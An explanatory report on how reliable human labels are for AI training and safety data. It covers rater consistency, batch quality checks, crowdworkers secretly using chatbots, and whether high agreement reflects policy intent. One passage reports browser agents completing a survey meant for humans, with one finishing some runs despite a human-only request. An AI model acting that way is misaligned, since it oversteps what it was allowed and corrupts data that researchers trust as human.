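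The simplest test is whether a rater gives similar scores to two prompts that ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found three such pairs. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Both prompts in one pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor to higher output while defeating its safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0.

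Large gaps were rare (5%) for two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, but common for the reactor prompts (24%) and for two questions about finding flaws in software (22%). The average score was 80 for the reactor prompt that mentioned ignoring alarms and 65 for the other, so many raters apparently thought the wording mattered, and carelessness doesn't explain all of the gaps. A single researcher had judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent.

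The study reports that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared the spread of each rater's scores within each theme with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. A rater counts as inconsistent if their scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

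The study split the raters at the median for consistency and simulated votes among five raters at a time, with 50 as the cutoff for calling a prompt harmful. "Removing inconsistent raters" therefore meant removing half of all the raters. The appendix reports that, compared with drawing from all raters, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone flipped about 11% of the labels.

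The more consistent raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the less consistent ones, so most of the flips from removing the less consistent half were presumably from harmless to harmful, though the paper doesn't count them by direction. Removing that half would raise the overall average by only about half of the 13 points, although the paper describes the full 13 as the shift caused by filtering.

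It is unclear whether the filtered labels are better. Prompts on the same theme can range from mild to extreme, so a rater who carefully distinguishes between them will give widely spread scores and may count as inconsistent. A rater who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous will look very consistent and also give higher scores. This could explain at least some of the link between consistency and strictness. There were no gold labels to check this against, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

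They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen for consistency. Giving raters the same item twice would test consistency more directly. The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their first answer. But raters who consistently misread the policy would still pass this check.

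### Quality checks and the stored label

Comparing raters' labels with the researchers' own can catch consistent misreadings of the policy. One project that trained a chatbot to be helpful and harmless hired its raters through a local data company. About 200 candidates took a test based on the researchers' answer key, and the 70 who remained had scored at least 90%. OpenAI used a less strict standard for InstructGPT, a soft cutoff of 75%. In the chatbot project, the company's quality team reviewed each batch of labels. The researchers then rechecked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked.

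This rule tests what developers care about, because the research team wrote the guidelines. It also rejects poor batches fairly reliably if the sample is large enough. The table shows the approximate chance that a batch passes when the researchers recheck 100 labels.

| Agreement across the whole batch | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|
| 92% | 82% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 88% | 33% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 80% | Under 1% |

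The rule is much less reliable for small batches. If the researchers recheck 20 labels from a batch of 200, the batch passes about one time in five even when agreement is only 80%.

When violations are rare, a high agreement rate can hide the most important errors, even in a large sample. If researchers consider 5% of the answers in a batch unsafe, a rater who marks everything safe will still agree with them 95% of the time. Measuring agreement separately on the unsafe answers would reveal the problem.

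Rechecking labels also depends on the researchers' reading of the policy. If the policy doesn't say how to treat deflection, the researchers may settle the question one way without noticing they've made a choice. A dataset can also pass a check of its individual labels and still lack an important kind of example. OpenAI's researchers audited samples every week, partly to find gaps in the instructions, but discovered the shortage of bad refusals only after training a model.

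Storing the labels can lose information too. According to Oesterling and colleagues, many safety datasets give only one label to each pair of user message and model reply. Anyone who trains a model on such data can't tell whether "unsafe" refers to the message or the reply. Recording which part broke which rule would avoid this but would give raters more work.

Labels can also become outdated when the policy changes. Mu and colleagues report that a model trained with outdated safety data refused too many safe requests. This could happen even if the raters had followed the policy at the time perfectly.

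## Crowdworkers who use language models to do the task

Agreement rates for crowdworkers are only meaningful if the workers made the judgments themselves. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, workers have been able to paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Workers paid by the task can earn more per hour this way, and buyers often can't tell. Researchers have estimated how often this happens with written answers, but there is much less evidence about labels, which may consist of a single click.

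### Two estimates from 2023

Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The task is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. It came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass it on, which also supplied summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed.

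The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart, using 128 of those older summaries, the 16 original abstracts and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It classified about 99% of held-out examples correctly. Of the workers' 46 distinct summaries, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely. The published estimate of 33% to 46% is therefore the range between two cutoffs, not a margin of error. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% intervals around the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

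The researchers also recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting, and used these records only to check the estimate. Workers typed five summaries entirely in the text box, and the classifier labeled all five as human. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still label all five correctly 13% of the time. The other 41 summaries involved pasting, but many workers had pasted parts of the abstract itself. Stronger evidence comes from 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no continuous text with the abstract. The classifier flagged 10 of these even at the strict cutoff. The researchers inferred ChatGPT use from the style of the text, and the pasting is consistent with that inference, but nobody observed a worker using ChatGPT.

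They caution that it is unclear whether the result generalizes to other tasks, especially ones that language models find difficult.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, used the same task on Prolific. Three ways of counting estimated language model use among 168 workers in July 2023 at 33% to 35%. The new classifier flagged 55% of summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the rest. Some of that 9% were probably false alarms, because workers who used ChatGPT without copying the abstract would have had to retype it.

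### Asking workers not to use AI

Later that month, the same team randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups. Some saw a request to summarize "in your own words", some saw a direct request not to use language models, and some saw neither. The researchers also showed some workers the abstract as an image and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table shows the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group.

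| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle reduced the estimate by a little over 40%. The gentler request had no clear effect by itself. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little.

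Asking workers not to use AI may do more to stop them from admitting it than to stop them from using it. Among workers who faced no obstacles to using ChatGPT, the direct request lowered the share who admitted using it from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of the share who used it fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers left especially clear signs of use, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly fast finish, and only 11 of them admitted it.

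The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, so they were better by that measure, but they were also much more alike. The direct request seemed to lower the quality of human work. Among summaries that the classifier labeled human, those written after the request kept about 6% fewer keywords.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Both of those studies are more than three years old, and chatbots have since become far more capable and popular. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They looked at behavior rather than writing style, and counted participants as suspected AI users if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using AI.

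| Workers | Task | Main evidence of AI use | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summary | Writing style | 33% to 46% | 20% to 61% |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summary | Writing style | 33% | 26% to 40% |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey | Pasting or admission | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Survey | Pasting or admission | 84% | 71% to 91% |

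The lower figure for Prolific in 2025 doesn't show that AI use fell there, because giving a short opinion is less work than summarizing a medical abstract, and a worker who retyped a chatbot's answer would have escaped notice.

The figure for Mechanical Turk is so high that it may not describe ordinary workers. Participants needed an approval rate above 98%, but 41% of them had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another Mechanical Turk group, the estimate fell to at least 27.5%. However, 29% of that group's responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question.

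For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI use. One suspicious answer in a thousand is enough for a researcher to say yes, so this figure doesn't estimate how many workers use AI. Researchers with more than five years of experience reported it more often (60%), so others may have missed it. Six of the 44 had kept the suspected answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

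Self-reported use of language models varies just as much. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using them to answer open-ended questions. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants reported using them, including the five flagged for copying and pasting.

### Whether attention checks still work

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, meant to catch people who aren't reading. Current models can usually answer such questions. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that AI-generated responses can pass standard quality checks. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tested correctly answered the study's multiple-choice comprehension question.

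Yet only 67% of their suspected AI users got that question right, compared with 91% of other participants. Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used a chatbot for the written answers but carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions on their own. If so, the question detected carelessness rather than AI use. Platform also confounds the comparison, because 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other participants were on Prolific.

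Open-ended checks separated the groups more clearly. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of suspected AI users answered in more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. Speed was less useful, because the difference in median time between suspected AI users (about ten minutes) and the others (six) wasn't statistically significant. In the other survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of it.

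Browser agents, which operate web pages on a user's behalf, could do the whole task without the worker. Xu and Malkin found no sign of them in their 2025 data, but tested three in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 attempts. When the survey asked for human answers only, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent finished 7 of 30. Across all versions of the survey, Claude and Perplexity finished 63 times and reported AI use in 61. For now, asking about AI use seems to detect these agents more reliably than it detects people who use language models, though newer agents or different instructions could change that.

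### Contractors and experts at data vendors

Paying for trained contractors or experts doesn't guarantee that a person did the work. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the contractors were hired to review ChatGPT prompts, and agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for AI-assisted shortcuts.

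An earlier case involved Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" program, which helped train Google's systems and was supposed to use authorities in relevant fields. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many of the spammers still got paid. The documents list "GPT-generated thought processes", gibberish and incorrect information among the kinds of spam.

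These reports show that some workers who label data for the companies use language models to do it, but they don't show how common this is. The number of people fired depends on how thoroughly the agencies checked and how reliable their methods were, and an audit based on writing style could also flag someone who did the work honestly.

### Why clicks are harder to check

No published study appears to measure how often real workers use AI for preference comparisons or safety labels. The summarization studies and the drone survey detected AI use only in written answers. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether anyone had used AI for the multiple-choice questions, which most resemble labeling.

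When a worker labels by clicking, there is no writing style for a classifier to analyze. Clicking also leaves less behavioral evidence, because a worker who asks a chatbot which answer is better doesn't need to paste anything back. The worker may still copy the two answers out of the task, but a careful rater might do the same to check a fact with a search engine.

AI use may be more or less common in labeling than in writing. Choosing a quick safety label may take less time than asking a chatbot. Comparing two long technical answers takes much more effort, and some projects also require a written justification, so workers could be as tempted to use AI there as they were for the medical summaries. The estimate of 33% to 46% shouldn't be used to argue that the rate in preference data is either high or low.

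### When the model's label is better

A worker who copies a model's answer may well submit a better label. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at classifying tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by whether they concerned content moderation. Political science students trained by the researchers supplied the gold labels. ChatGPT matched those labels about 25 percentage points more often than the workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

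The comparison included only texts on which two students agreed, so the 25 points apply to relatively clear cases. The students could also have agreed on a wrong label. Still, ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and the workers had the platform's "master" qualification.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with a more subjective task. The benchmark tests whether chatbots help users stay in control of their own decisions, for instance by asking clarifying questions or declining to make a major life choice for them. OpenAI's o3 scored the chatbots' answers against a rubric, and 468 Prolific workers scored 900 of the same answers, with about five workers per answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average score, and 0.320 between each worker and the average of the others.

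The average of five people's scores varies less than one person's scores, so a consistent judge can match the average better than an individual does without having better judgment. The researchers don't treat the workers' scores as ground truth, but they tended to side with o3 when they read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed. If some workers consulted a chatbot, that could also have raised their agreement with o3. The study's attention checks wouldn't necessarily have detected this.

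### Higher agreement from fewer judgments

Suppose three workers compare pairs of answers, and each picks the better one 70% of the time when judging alone. They all use the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Each worker copies it on a random 40% of pairs. Two workers will both copy on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs, where they always agree. On the other 84%, at least one of them judges alone, and they agree 58% of the time, as two independent raters would. Their overall agreement is

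0.16 + 0.84 × 0.58 = 0.65

Agreement has risen from 58% to 65%, but nobody has become more accurate. The next table extends the example. Its third column converts agreement into accuracy with the earlier formula, which assumes independent errors.

| Pairs each worker copies | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy the formula implies | True accuracy | Accuracy of a majority of three | Independent judgments among three |
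|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 70% | 70% | 78% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 65% | 77% | 70% | 75% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 79% | 88% | 70% | 72% | 1.5 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |

The last column uses a standard formula from survey statistics, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of workers and ρ is the correlation between two workers' errors. In this example, ρ is the share of pairs that both workers copy. If all three workers copy every answer, their three judgments are equivalent to one.

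A more accurate chatbot would make the labels more accurate, but three workers would still supply fewer than three independent judgments. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and each worker copied its answer on 40% of pairs, each worker's accuracy would rise from 70% to 78% and the majority vote's from 78% to 86%.

Real models behave much like the one in the example. In tests by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% to 97% of the time on average, depending on a setting that controls randomness, while two trained students agreed 79% of the time. Yet ChatGPT's accuracy was only 59% to 83% when it classified texts as relevant or irrelevant. The Mechanical Turk workers agreed just 56% of the time, which suggests that few of them were copying the same model.

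Workers who use different companies' chatbots would not give fully independent labels either. Sturgeon and colleagues compared four LLM judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found pairwise alpha between 0.72 and 0.80. Some of that agreement reflects correct judgments, but the review that found nine LLM judges to be worth about two independent votes suggests that models also share many errors.

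Agreement with other raters is a poor way to find people who copy their labels from a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) replaced some raters' labels with GPT-4's in the MultiPref comparisons and in a set of social media comments labeled for toxicity. It also added simulated raters who clicked at random or nearly always chose the most common label, then scored all raters by how often they agreed with others. A randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen fake one only 65% of the time on MultiPref and 60% on toxicity, where 50% is chance. In MultiPref, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human's labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

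An alternative method looks for agreement between raters that a model's labels can't explain. The buyer first gets GPT-4's own label for each pair of answers. Suppose GPT-4 prefers answer A on 60 of 100 pairs. Honest raters will choose B on some of those 60, and they will tend to choose it on the same ones. Someone who copied GPT-4 will choose A on nearly all 60, so their label on one pair will match another rater's label on a different pair about as often as it matches that rater's label on the same pair. The method subtracts the rate of matches on different pairs from the rate on the same pair, so a copier scores near zero. It ranked original raters above fake ones 85% of the time on MultiPref and 91% on toxicity data.

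These results come from simulations in which the copiers and the buyer used the same model. The researchers couldn't check whether the original labels were honest, so they treated them all as honest. The method also assumes that human judgment is the standard. If a model were much more accurate than the workers, any agreement among the workers beyond what the model's answers explain could be mostly shared mistakes, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that the method might then reward those mistakes.

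### Open and hidden use of a model

If models often label better than crowdworkers, a developer can use an LLM judge directly. The developer then knows which model and instructions produced each label, and knows to count ten labels from the same model as roughly one opinion. It can also measure the judge's errors against gold labels, including any tendency to side with crowds or experts, and replace the judge if it makes too many errors. When a paid worker secretly uses a chatbot, the developer knows none of this and pays a person's wage for a label it could have bought for a fraction of a cent.

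Hidden use does the most damage when human labels serve as a check on models. Suppose an LLM judge matches genuine human labels 65% of the time, but a quarter of the "human" labels secretly came from the same model, which matches itself 95% of the time. The measured agreement would be

0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 95% = 72.5%

The judge would then seem to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other in typical preference data. A reward model trained on those labels would partly learn the chatbot's preferences, while its developer believed it was learning people's.

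Crowdworkers can use AI and still make their own judgments, for example by asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term before they choose an answer. If they ask it which answer is better, they may not be making a judgment of their own. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 61 of 120 researchers named situations where crowdworkers could acceptably use AI for part of the work, most often to polish grammar, while 14 said it was never acceptable. The stored label doesn't show how a worker used AI, so some of the researchers recommended asking workers to disclose what help they had used. The 2023 experiment suggests that many would not admit it, especially if the instructions had forbidden AI.

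## Whether higher agreement means labels closer to policy intent

Developers rarely know how a policy's writers would label each item, so they often judge labels by how much raters agree. This is reasonable because if the writers intend one label for an item and two raters give different ones, at least one rater is wrong.

With two possible labels, it is easy to work out how much low agreement limits accuracy. When two raters disagree, exactly one is right. When they agree, at best both are. If they agree on a share A of the items, their average accuracy can be no higher than

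(1 + A) / 2

If two raters agree on 73% of items, their average accuracy can be at most 86.5%, even if their errors are related. But raters who agree can both be wrong, so their average accuracy can be as low as (1 − A) / 2, where A is the agreement rate, or 13.5% in this case. Raising agreement to 90% moves the limits to 95% and 5%, so higher agreement allows higher accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. At 100% agreement, any accuracy from 0% to 100% is possible.

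Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. Most of those who had managed raters tried to reach high agreement. Several said that high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but they felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

Researchers also judge models against the rate at which labelers agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed on 71.4% of them. The paper treats this rate as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels, and attributes most of its own model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. Even if that is right, it shows only that the model has learned what these experts tend to prefer.

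### Raters who agree and are wrong

Suppose a developer has 100 pairs of answers, and its policy favors the longer answer in 70 of them. One group of raters always picks the longer answer, so its members always agree with each other and are right 70% of the time. Another group reads carefully, and each member is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two careful raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

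| | Always pick the longer answer | Careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 100% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy of one rater | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 70% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the 30 pairs where the shorter answer is better | 0% | 85% |

A developer who compared only the first row would hire the wrong group. The last row matters most for training, because the first group's labels would give a model no examples in which a short answer was preferred.

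Correcting for chance doesn't necessarily help. If the software shuffles the answers and records each choice as "first" or "second", raters who always pick the longer answer have a kappa of 1, while the careful raters have about 0.49. The problem shows up only if the developer records the choices as "longer" or "shorter". The raters who always pick the longer answer then give every pair the same label, so chance agreement is also 100% and kappa is undefined.

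*PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences. In one check, the first annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and the second accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was zero. *PairPref* points out that agreement on the most common answer doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions.

Raters can adopt the same shortcut without coordinating. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Consulting the same chatbot has a similar effect.

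Developers can make matters worse by dropping the raters who agree least with the others. In the example, a careful rater agrees 64% of the time with a rater who always picks the longer answer. On a team of three careful raters and two who always pick the longer answer, each careful rater agrees with the rest of the team 69% of the time on average, compared with 73% for each of the other two. The developer would therefore drop a careful rater first, even though most of the team is careful.

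### Clarifying the rules

Clarifying an ambiguous rule is the most promising way to raise agreement, because raters no longer have to guess what its writers meant. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) describes a case from Meta, where the team was building a test for reward models that judge answers about images. They paid experts $250 an hour to say whether each answer was correct and which of two was better, with three experts judging each item.

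In pilot rounds, some experts marked answers as wrong over points that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers revised the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as these for images, reasoning and knowledge. The share of unanimous correctness judgments rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the rate of "non-disagreement" on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

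If three people give yes-or-no answers and are unanimous 61% of the time, pairs of them agree 74% of the time on average. At 75% unanimity, pairs agree 83% of the time. If errors were independent and each item had one right answer, this increase in agreement would mean that each expert's accuracy had risen from about 85% to 91%.

However, the revision also changed which label was right. An answer that confidently says the liquid is oil might count as incorrect under the old instructions and correct under the new ones. The researchers wanted a test of clear mistakes, so the new labels are probably closer to their intent. If a developer instead wanted models to admit what they can't see, the same revision would have moved the labels further from its intent while raising agreement by the same amount. Yasunaga and colleagues report no comparison with their own labels, which could have shown whether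 the new labels were closer to their intent.

The final instructions also list "reasoning error" among the major errors but mistakenly define it as fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning. The experts presumably worked out what the researchers meant, since applying the definition literally would have penalized good answers. So raters sometimes follow the researchers' intent better by not taking the instructions literally.

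Rewording a rule can also raise agreement by changing what the rule means, without this being obvious. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether answers complied with rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The model judged each answer in 12 ways, using strategies from legal interpretation such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. The researchers then used other models to rewrite five of the most disputed rules until the 12 readings mostly agreed.

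They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. On 5,000 real conversations, the average fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 for the original rules to below 0.10 for the new ones. One original rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule says that it must not "promote or condone" them. (The paper's discussion describes this change in reverse, but its list of rules is clear.)

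A bread recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but plainly complies with the revised one. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with torture, which may explain why the readings converged. The revised rule would also allow a neutral account of how a regime tortured prisoners, which the original rule's writers might have wanted to exclude. Seven people checked the revisions, and for each one the researchers selected, most saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments don't necessarily match the rulemaker's intent.

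### Asking narrower questions

The comparison of the two clinician studies suggested that detailed forms can help raters agree. But a verdict calculated from a checklist may differ from the one people would give if asked directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), using invented rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

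One group of Mechanical Turk workers saw the three features but not the rule and ticked those that were present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any of them. Another group saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each group labeled 2,000 items per rule, with 20 people per item.

The checklist produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For 38% of the meals, the two groups' labels differed by more than chance would explain.

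Errors adding up across features could explain part of this. A person who wrongly ticks each feature 10% of the time will record a violation on 27% of harmless items. But the workers who judged directly also said which features they saw, and they reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the checklist group. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

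Training models on checklist labels to predict direct judgments hurt them as much as adding 20% to 40% random errors or removing at least half of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting direct judgments for models that will apply rules. That makes sense if whoever wrote the rule wants it applied as people would apply it. Someone who wants to exclude every large dog, with no benefit of the doubt, might find the checklist more faithful to their intent.

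Changing what raters count can raise agreement too. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting each other, and the researchers on that project couldn't agree whether to count a repeated remark once or three times. To raise agreement, they switched to longer passages and counted each passage once. The labels then no longer recorded repetition, which the interviewee thought mattered because a jury may be more affected by a claim it hears five times than by one it hears once.

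### Removing disputed items

Dropping the items on which raters disagree always raises the agreement figures, and it can make the remaining labels more accurate. If two of the careful raters label the 100 pairs and the developer keeps only the 74.5 or so on which they agree, 97% of those labels are right.

The result is very different if one rater is careful and the other always picks the longer answer. They agree on 64 pairs, and 93% of those labels are right, compared with an average accuracy of 77.5% for the two raters before filtering. But all 64 labels favor the longer answer, so a reward model trained on them could learn to pick the longer answer every time.

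Such filtering is common. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree and another 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific. It reports an alpha of 0.701. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped comparisons that ended in a tie or a three-way split. A test may need clear answers, but a high score on it doesn't show how a model handles the excluded cases, which for a safety policy may be the ones it was written to settle.

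Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether labels with high agreement produce better reward models. They used OpenAI's public summary comparisons, some of which had many votes. The votes split 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on another. They argue that one-sided pairs like the second may teach a model little about finer differences.

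They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a balanced range of agreement, and a random sample. The balanced set gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 would mean that the scores and the ratings put the summaries in the same order.

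| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor then used the reward models to train a small summarizer. The balanced set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst, measured by word overlap with human summaries. They conclude that developers should encourage good agreement but include examples with a range of agreement levels, because a model trained only on clear cases may learn superficial features.

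The evidence against low-agreement data is stronger than the evidence against high-agreement data. The high-agreement model was the best at ranking summaries by factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality. The random and balanced sets had similar mixes of agreement, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35, so some of the other differences in the table may also be due to chance. The accuracy test used raters' own choices as the standard, so it can't show which model came closest to what OpenAI's researchers wanted.

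In a newer experiment, training only on unanimous labels made almost no difference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three people judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. Meta trained some reward models only on pairs with unanimous labels, and others on every pair, using one of its three labels chosen at random. On test pairs with unanimous labels, one type of reward model reached 70.9% accuracy when trained only on unanimous pairs and 71.0% when trained on all pairs, compared with 66.8% before training.

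Filtering the test data made a much bigger difference. When the test included every pair, each with one randomly chosen label, the same reward models scored 59.0% and 60.2%, compared with 59.0% before training. Meta concludes that single labels are too noisy to measure progress. But this test presumably included the unanimous pairs, so the tiny overall gain suggests that the models had not improved on disputed pairs and had perhaps become slightly worse. A developer who tested only on unanimous pairs would not have noticed this. Meta also cautions that how engaging a reply is depends on taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

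### Choosing raters who match the authors

Selecting raters by their agreement with the policy's authors is safer than selecting them by their agreement with each other, because it compares their labels with the intended ones. Selecting them this way doesn't necessarily make raters agree with each other more. The contractors OpenAI screened for InstructGPT agreed with each other less than an unscreened group did.

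Raters who resemble the policy's writers may also share their blind spots. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying the same biases. If neither the writers nor the raters know that a phrase is a slur in another country, they will all mark it safe, and comparing their labels will not reveal the mistake.

Replacing raters also doesn't fix an unclear policy. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as a sign of careless work and refused to pay large numbers of raters, though disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions or items were unclear. Besides the misunderstandings, ambiguous rules and differing values discussed earlier, Harvey and colleagues identify two other sources of bad labels, which clearer rules won't fix. The item may lack the information needed to decide, as when a photograph is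 too blurred, or the wrong kind of rater may have supplied the label, as when a chatbot answers a survey of human preferences.

### Testing for intent directly

The most direct test is to have the people who wrote the policy label a sample of items without seeing the raters' labels, because people tend to adopt a judgment they have just seen. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which people working alongside a language model adopted labels they would not have chosen on their own.

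Policy authors make mistakes too. If a rater matches the policy's intent 85% of the time and an author working quickly matches it 90% of the time, with independent errors, they will agree on only 78% of items. A developer who treats the author's labels as correct would then underestimate the rater's accuracy. Having at least two authors label the sample separately and then discuss their differences gives a better standard. But authors usually have little time, so the sample will be small and may contain few of the rare violations that matter most.

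Developers can reuse the authors' labels by hiding the items among raters' ordinary work, but they need to choose the items carefully. If a developer draws 20 of the example's pairs at random and requires 15 correct answers, a rater who always picks the longer answer has about a 42% chance of passing. If the developer instead chooses 20 pairs so that the shorter answer is better in exactly half, that rater gets 10 right and fails, while a careful rater still passes 93% of the time. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees stressed that unrepresentative gold labels will systematically miss problems. Raters may also learn to recognize the hidden items if the developer reuses them too often.

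A more serious problem is that gold labels can reflect one author's habits. For example, an author might dislike answers that open with an apology, although the policy doesn't mention apologies. If this habit makes 10% of the gold labels contradict the policy, a rater who follows the policy perfectly scores 90%, and one who has picked up the habit scores 100%. Feedback based on the gold labels will then teach the other raters the same habit. Having a second author label the gold items independently, and asking both to name the rule behind each label, would catch some of these cases.

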